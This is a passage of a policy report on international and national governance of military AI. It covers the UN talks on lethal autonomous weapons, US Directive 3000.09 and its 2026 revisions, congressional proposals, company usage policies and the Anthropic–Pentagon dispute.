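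The 2023 mandate got around this deadlock by postponing the dispute. Governments that wanted a treaty and those that did not could both work on a list of elements, because nobody had to say what the list was for. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" at the second session in 2024, and delegates worked on it until the mandate ended. They still had not finished on the last afternoon, 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", and delegates reached agreement early the next morning.

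### What the elements contain

The following week, In den Bosch summarised the result for diplomats in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements begin with the working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. They then confirm that humanitarian law applies to such weapons and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They also require human control and judgment, list measures to reduce risk, and end by addressing responsibility and accountability.

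Many states want such rules to have two tiers. As Bruun and colleagues explain, the first tier would prohibit any autonomous weapon that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and the second would limit all the others. The first tier would cover a weapon whose effects the user cannot confine to military targets. A ship's missile defence would fall into the second, perhaps with a rule about where the crew may switch it on.

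The first tier, a ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, repeats existing law unless it specifies which weapons those are. The UN General Assembly has already reaffirmed that nobody may use such weapons, but states have not agreed on which ones fall into that category. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, which would partly settle the question.

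States have found human control just as hard to agree on. Some long argued that the law requires "meaningful human control", while others replied that the human involvement it requires depends on the circumstances. As a compromise, In den Bosch proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states had endorsed by 2025. The phrase allows looser supervision of a ship's gun at sea than of a weapon used near a town. But states still disagree about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States considers them useful guidance on how to obey the law but denies that they are legally required.

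In the final week, states even disputed the order of the words. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean participant's account, describes how "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment". The United States wanted control first, with support from Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that an army might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. China, Brazil, Pakistan, Ireland and Norway also preferred the original order. They lost, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence under which people must decide what measures the law requires and carry them out, however they exercise control. A commander might, for instance, have to narrow the area in which a drone can attack, or make sure that someone can stop it if civilians appear.

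Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, in the last round of bargaining, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In den Bosch pointed out that it still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and that its risk measures apply at various stages of a weapon's life.

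The loss of "reliability" is the most important change for anyone who hoped to base tests on the text. Engineers can measure reliability, but it is much less clear how to measure a commander's understanding of a weapon, or how much understanding is enough.

Some governments think they have conceded little. In its statement on the last afternoon, Turkey said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, that the word "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that human control need not be constant or direct. It also opposes ever using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Austria, which joined the same consensus, wants the text to become a protocol.

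### The November 2026 conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In den Bosch had said in March that the deadline would realistically be missed, according to ThePrint.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Three campaigning groups, including Human Rights Watch, had asked for a mandate to finish a new protocol within a year. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 parties to the CCW said they were ready to move towards negotiations on an instrument, without saying it had to be binding. A year later, 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties, supported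 negotiating a binding one.

By November, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours on the final night debating a few words.

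One of those words was "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, some delegations would not accept it. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts will draft it and recommend its legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible. Thoeni expects the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. States therefore still have to sort weapons into the two groups that the two-tier approach requires.

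Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. According to Anews, she also regretted that the procedural quarrels had kept the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said governments had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

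As campaigners point out, the decision doesn't oblige any army to change what it does. But the 2026 mandate goes further than the 2021 one, which gave delegates a topic and ten days to discuss it. Delegates now have a text that every party has accepted and instructions to draft an instrument. Russia, the United States and Israel can still each block a binding protocol, whether 70 states want one or 127.

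### The second track

Governments discuss the rest of military AI elsewhere, mostly in the General Assembly. States vote there, so no single government can block a resolution, but the resolutions are not binding.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on other military AI. The first passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, including China and Turkey. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against it. The second passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The same governments opposed it, except for Belarus, which abstained. A year earlier, the United States had voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues think the change of American administration helps explain the shift, along with rising international tension and objections to the wording.

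In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution on autonomous weapons, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That is more states than the CCW has parties. A month later in Geneva, only about 100 states backed binding rules. The two votes of support are compatible, because a government can support negotiating an instrument while hoping it will be voluntary.

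On military AI more generally, the Assembly has so far only compared views. Secretary-General Guterres's 2025 report recommended a dedicated process open to all states. The Assembly responded with the three days of informal exchanges planned for Geneva in June 2026, which are open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. The resolution asked participants to share their views on the report and gave them no text to negotiate. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat the UN discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI.

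Two voluntary initiatives began outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The 2023 summit set up the independent commission that reported in September 2025. The organisers moved the third summit from that month to February 2026. The United States leads the other initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of November 2023. Governments that endorse it make a political commitment to good practice, such as legal reviews, testing and training. Unlike the GGE, both initiatives cover decision support as well as weapons. But Guterres's report records a worry that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the rules and weaken talks that include every state.

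### What falls between the tracks

Maven, the software behind the American strikes on Iran, illustrates the gap. It is not an autonomous weapon under the GGE's description, so the elements do not apply to it. It belongs in the exchanges on military AI, where nobody has yet begun to draft rules. States told Guterres that AI which directly supports combat should be a priority for future dialogue, but they have not given any group the job of closing this gap.

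The adopted description may have made the boundary of a weapon system less stable. Earlier drafts required a weapon and its technological components to be "functionally integrated", while the final one requires only that they are "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station sends data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the older wording would have excluded the station. The new wording fits a looser network, in which one sensor finds a possible target, a separate program analyses it and whichever weapon is nearest attacks. The network's members can change from one attack to the next. On Sari's reading, equipment that is not itself a weapon could count as part of such a network, and need a legal review under Article 36, just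 because it can send data to an autonomous weapon.

The same ranking program could therefore fall under the GGE's text or outside it, depending on whether an officer approves its list. The officer may catch a mistake, but the program's data can contain the same error whether or not an officer reviews the list, and neither forum is tasked with finding it.

Some uses of autonomous weapons also lack a forum. The elements now cover only humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict, so they leave out police use of these weapons in peacetime. At a meeting in New York in May 2025, states discussed police use, but the Assembly's resolution that December only encouraged "further exchanges" and set no date for them. A separate resolution covers AI in nuclear command, but no nuclear-weapon state supported it.

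### Treaty, guidance or existing law?

Austria's delegation argued for a treaty in September, saying that without one, each government will interpret the law in its own way, and those interpretations may undermine the law. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals will find it easier to obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A weapon is also easier to ban before most armies have bought it and trained their soldiers to depend on it.

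The usual objection to a treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out. Supporters can reply that other governments could proceed without them, either outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or through the General Assembly. Such a treaty would bind its members and might make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. But governments may abandon a ban when they feel threatened by a neighbour that kept the weapon. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia.

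Russia told the other CCW parties that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how its forces exercise control. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The General Assembly's resolution partly supports this last point, recognising that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. A ban might therefore rule out a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the artillery it would replace.

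Another advantage of existing law is that it binds states that would never sign a new treaty. But governments cannot simply apply the law on human control when they disagree about what it says. Austria believes that it requires such control, and the United States does not. Practical work can narrow that gap. UNIDIR has prepared a field manual with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air and legal questions about each, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If military lawyers from ten countries gave ten different answers about the same drone, that would be good evidence for Austria's argument.

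Voluntary guidance is quicker to write and easier to change than a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating. A treaty that took six years to negotiate could describe machines that armies no longer used, whereas governments can revise guidance every year. They can also extend it to decision support without agreeing on what counts as a weapon. Human Rights Watch objected in 2021 that voluntary measures would open the way to widespread use of autonomous weapons. A more practical weakness is that governments can abandon such commitments as easily as they make them. The United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons a year after voting for one.

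The dispute over legal status can distract from what the rules would require. Turkey believes that a protocol copying the September elements word for word would give it no new obligations. A voluntary code against letting weapons select people as targets would be stricter, though nobody could enforce it. Governments have barely compared their positions on decision support, so guidance is the realistic place to start there. The case for a binding rule is stronger for autonomous weapons that target people, because states have had 13 years to study the problem and the proposed prohibition is short enough to understand.

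### Verifying software

If two rival states agreed that a person must approve every attack by their drones, compliance would be hard to verify. A permitted drone and a forbidden one may have the same hardware and differ only in whether the software waits for approval. Even if inspectors found the right software, they could not rule out a later update that removed the approval step.

Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Because the missiles carried different warheads, inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons the warheads gave off. Such methods produce physical measurements that trained experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard. AI has no equivalent. Researchers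 are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the researchers' methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Even perfect methods would need access to the software, and few armed forces would let a rival examine the code that guides their weapons. In a September statement, Turkey insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Records of past attacks could instead show whether someone approved each one, but the attacker keeps those records and may have good military reasons to hide them.

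This is a serious difficulty for a treaty, though not a decisive one. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, and outsiders can't check in advance whether an army will respect voluntary guidance or the existing law on proportionality. The problem is worst for an agreement that requires rivals to give up something they badly want, such as a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, because each side would gain a lot by cheating and would be unlikely to catch the other.

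Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, partly because countries are still working out what they want from AI. They do not propose copying nuclear treaties. AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development and it needs no large, visible factories. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control research, together with diplomats. They would begin by defining precisely which behaviours of military AI make a crisis more dangerous, so that inspectors could at least know what to look for.

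More researchers would help with measurement, but many of the obstacles in Geneva were political. Russia objected to a binding protocol for reasons other than the lack of a good test for autonomy. Similarly, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 even though both countries had decades of experience in counting them.

In the meantime, Fujimoto and Benz see more promise in confidence-building measures, which do not limit any weapon. A government might announce a test of automated border guns a week ahead, or keep a telephone line open so that it can explain a malfunction before the other side responds. Neither step requires either side to read the other's code. Guterres has recommended that states develop such measures region by region. Neighbours with automated weapons along the same border would gain the most from them.

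## How do national governments and AI companies limit military use?

The UN talks may not produce an instrument until 2028. For now, the limits on military AI come mostly from governments' own rules and from the terms on which companies sell their models. The United States publishes unusually detailed rules for autonomous weapons. In 2026 it began rewriting them while in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over whether a company may add its own limits.

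### How an American weapon gets approved

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not ban any weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon, and that human judgment does not require manual control. An officer who decides when and where to launch an autonomous drone may therefore have exercised enough judgment without seeing its target.

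Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place. The directive exempts four groups:

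- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

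A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is exempt, but it would need the full review if the Navy wanted it to fire at people by itself. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is looser because it depends on intended use. A commander must still get approval before letting such a weapon choose its own targets.

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that finds and attacks one model of enemy tank. At the first review, officials check that the munition will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, and will stop or request instructions if it cannot. They also look at the risk to anyone who is not a target, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second review, they expect results from realistic tests, including some against an enemy who tries to fool the munition. Operators must be trained and must be able to switch off its functions. The Army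 must also show that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

If engineers retrain the munition to hunt lorries, it needs a new review because its targets have changed. If they only install better recognition software, someone has to decide whether the new algorithm differs "substantially" from the old one, and the directive includes no measure for this. It also sets no maximum error rate. It requires an under secretary to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. The directive assigns responsibility more clearly than the risk categories in company frameworks do, but its thresholds are less specific.

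Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define such a need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The Pentagon must still test the weapon and review its legality, though a government in a hurry may shorten both steps. Under a provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon covered and the expected duration. It can put the details in a classified annex.

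The public learns very little about the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Without at least a count of applications and refusals, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews stop bad weapons, improve them or approve everything submitted.

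### What happens inside the programmes

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon follows its own AI guidance. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. It asked about six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. Unlike a directive, the principles are not binding.

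Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The office that helps teach the rest of the Pentagon about these principles was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the others.

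Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds. Under Directive 3000.09, that office judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard for realistic testing. The requirement for rigorous tests would be less effective if there were fewer people to run them or question the results.

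### The 2026 revisions

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, which became public in June through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as having a human in the loop, and envisions moving to systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

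The same document warns against relying too much on AI output and says that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise a particular weapon, which would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09. The chapter may matter more for decision support, because targeting doctrine covers finding and ranking targets, which the directive leaves out. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

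The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official went further, saying that Directive 3000.09 holds that a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without further input from an operator, so it does not require this. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is true but a much weaker assurance.

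On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The memorandum indicates what the government wants from the update. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI and to ensure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines each term; controllability, for example, means being able to monitor and correct a system. It also gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for test and evaluation. Unlike the directive, these requirements cover AI throughout national security work, including software that only gives advice. The memorandum replaced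 a Biden administration memorandum and its guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI and others that needed extra safeguards. That list was probably the closest the American government had come to a risk category for AI outside weapons.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the update should extend the directive beyond drones to the software that commands them. Such software can combine sensor data, assign targets to hundreds of drones and determine when they strike. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They aim to help the United States field such systems faster and want it to start experimenting now in its own exercises.

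Bondar and Mande's proposal would close a gap by bringing a fully automated command system under the directive's review. It would not clearly cover Maven, because the Pentagon says an officer approves each strike. In another passage, however, they include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and a program that recommends targets could meet that description. An update to the directive based on their proposal would have to choose between the narrower and broader definitions.

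Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about an update because armed forces want weapons that work. Commanders have good reason to reject a drone that attacks their own side, but less reason to notice a system that hits the wrong houses in a city they can't enter. Horowitz himself thinks Congress should legislate to keep people central to decisions about force.

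Some of the changes are only about speed. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and that one service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. There is a sound argument for faster approval, since soldiers can die while waiting for it. But many of these weapons could qualify for the directive's exemptions for local defence, which would leave the legal and safety reviews among the few remaining checks. Officials will probably reject fewer requests if they must justify every refusal under a deadline.

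### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for a command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and adapt them rapidly.

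The president can create the command under existing law, as he did with Space Command in 2019, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, and the broad budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports weak support for the command in this year's defence bill. The memo provides for this problem by stating that the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

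The command could improve oversight by making one officer answerable for weapons that several services now buy separately, and by gathering records of failures in one place. But the published plans are about buying and fielding, and a Senate proposal for a similar command would give that command its own authority over operational testing. The officer responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly would then also help decide whether the drones were ready, while the independent testing office shrank.

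The Pentagon's funding choices reflect the same priorities. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the request for the group's next budget at roughly $54 billion. The department made that request when its responsible AI office had three people, though Congress may not approve the sum.

### What Congress has done and might do

Congress regulates the Pentagon mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act sets up a team from across the department to assess AI models and oversee their use. This could become important for decision support because the team assesses models rather than weapons.

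The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for the 2027 fiscal year would go much further. It would write the directive's review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer remove it alone. According to Liang, covered systems would need, among other things, a way for people to supervise and stop them, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban.

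The committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of the technology. According to NOTUS, it would prohibit planning attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment, but it does not define those levels. Because the rule covers planning, it would still apply to decision-support software. The record-keeping requirement could matter most in practice, because after a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could check what the software recommended and why instead of relying on officials' memories.

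The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Republican Senator Mike Rounds gave a reason for such caution when he told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. That is a good argument against writing error rates or model names into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring logs or an off switch, which will still make sense for the next generation of systems.

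Neither version had become law by mid-November, and the two chambers still had to negotiate a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mostly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over in January. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Jack Reed as the Democrat in line to chair the Senate committee. Reed co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its AI provisions, so those provisions have a good chance of returning if negotiators drop them this year.

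### Britain and China

Britain applies a similar standard to a wider range of systems. The November 2024 version of the Ministry of Defence's instructions on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An earlier policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The word "appropriate" leaves British commanders about as much discretion as American ones. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so it applies to a program that ranks targets as well as a drone that attacks them. British officials therefore don't have to decide whether a system is a weapon before asking who is responsible for its risks.

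China's best-known official statements are papers for the UN talks, not instructions to its own forces. In 2018 it proposed that a weapon should count as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it has five features, including no human intervention throughout its task, no way to stop it once it has started, and an ability to learn that takes it beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little. A 2022 paper separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. A drone with a working off switch therefore has a good chance of counting as acceptable, even if it chooses many targets itself. Without published approval rules, outsiders cannot tell who in the Chinese armed forces would check that the off switch works.

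### How the companies relaxed their rules

AI companies used to restrict military use more than governments did. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the programme that led to today's targeting platform. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons. By the end of that year, it was working with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

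In 2024 Anthropic also began to allow selected government agencies to use Claude for purposes that its general policy restricts, such as analysing foreign intelligence. It later built versions of the model for classified work. By 2025 the Pentagon had contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The companies said that democracies should lead in AI and that their armed forces needed good tools. They also had a new and very large customer. Either motive could explain the policies, so the policies alone don't show which mattered more. Companies can also withdraw voluntary limits easily, as Google did when it edited a web page to end a promise it had made less than seven years earlier.

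### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's military contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight within it. By this reasoning, an AI company should have no more say over how the military uses its product than a jet engine supplier has over a pilot's targets. The Pentagon also said that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, and that it did not want to ask a company's permission during a war.

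Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data that agencies may legally buy. The comparison with jet engines also has a weakness, because an engine maker does tell the air force how hot its engine can safely run. Anthropic saw the limit on weapons partly as a similar warning.

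On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon time to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep out suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. The bombing of Iran began the next day, with Claude reportedly still in use. Liang describes the government's actions in February and March as unprecedented treatment of a prominent American technology company.

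The government issued the formal designations in March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The government answered that it needed suppliers it could trust not to interfere with military operations. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, sided with Anthropic at the first stage and temporarily blocked the measures before her. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The California court ruled again on 27 August and the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

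The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring takes this to mean ending contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

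The memorandum plainly forbids a remote switch that turns off a targeting system during a battle, but its wording might allow a clause that says a model is unfit to guide weapons, as long as the clause doesn't let the company cut off access. If the company can't enforce that clause, though, the customer is free to ignore it.

### Contracts in place of public rules

The dispute arose partly because no public rule covered the case. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its review, so Anthropic's contract was stricter than government policy, although no voter or legislator helped write the contract.

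A contract can be a useful safeguard. Developers know their models' weaknesses better than most customers do, and they can change their terms in a week, while Congress has spent months on one bill. A restriction can also draw public attention to a gap in the law. Senators introduced several bills on military AI in the months after the dispute, and Liang attributes the interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy.

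But a contract binds only the company that signs it. If one supplier refuses to let its model guide weapons, the Pentagon can buy from another, use an open model or train its own. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published terms let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the terms hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at the time of the agreement, even if the government later weakens them. However, the 2023 directive does not require human control over each attack, so the clause prohibits much less than it seems to.

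Contracts are also hard to check. Companies usually publish only selected passages, and a supplier may not see how officers use its model on a classified network. Civilians in another country who are harmed by a breach are not parties to the contract and would have little chance of enforcing it.

Bondar and Mande want the government to own the software that directs its drones, so that a chief executive's decision can't disrupt a war. That worry is reasonable, but a chief executive who can add a safeguard can also remove it to win a contract, as several companies have shown since 2024. The Senate's requirements for supervision, records and a way to stop the weapon would apply to every covered system, whoever built it. They would still permit fully autonomous weapons, so they wouldn't guarantee the restriction Anthropic refused to drop.

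## What would a separate category require in practice?

A separate risk category could cover military systems that the Pentagon's directive and suppliers' contracts do not. But someone would first have to decide where it belongs among the existing lists, what it measures and who can act on the results.

### Three designs

A separate category would give military AI its own definition, tests and owner. The closest thing to a draft is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the US Senate in June. It would require the defense secretary to designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, nuclear targeting and launch, and cyber operations that reach beyond the department's own networks. Before any such use began, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department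 had tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failure modes and given operators a way to switch it off. Congress would get notice 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. However, the notice requirement covers only the first deployment in each category of application, so a second targeting tool might be deployed without notice.

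A weapons-misuse subcategory would put military AI next to biological weapons and cyberattacks. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) lists three kinds of high-risk capability: CBRN, offensive cyber, and autonomous or semi-autonomous military functions, such as recognising targets in cluttered images. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger is proportional to the computing power used to build it. Limits on computing power would miss the models that Ukraine's forces run on modest hardware, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They would also miss Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to find radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

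Gupta and Reddie define weaponisation by intent and capability. A system counts if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. It also counts if it is immediately capable of doing either, or materially helps to do so. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find tanks does not count.

This definition suits exports and armed groups better than it suits an army's own software. Gupta and Reddie want the government to use benchmark results to decide which chips, data and models to restrict, but an army choosing a model for its own use would want one with a high score.

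It is also unclear which heading the subcategory belongs under. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) puts lethal autonomous weapons under "model autonomy", together with self-replication. A model crosses the paper's threshold if people can use it to develop offensive weapons of this kind. Ordinary image recognition can already help with that, so the threshold does little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

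A military layer would keep the existing categories and add military questions to each. The cyber team would test agents that attack power grids for a government, and the loss-of-control team would test whether targeting software follows its operators' intent. Similarly, a provision in a May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the Pentagon's policies to any AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about force.

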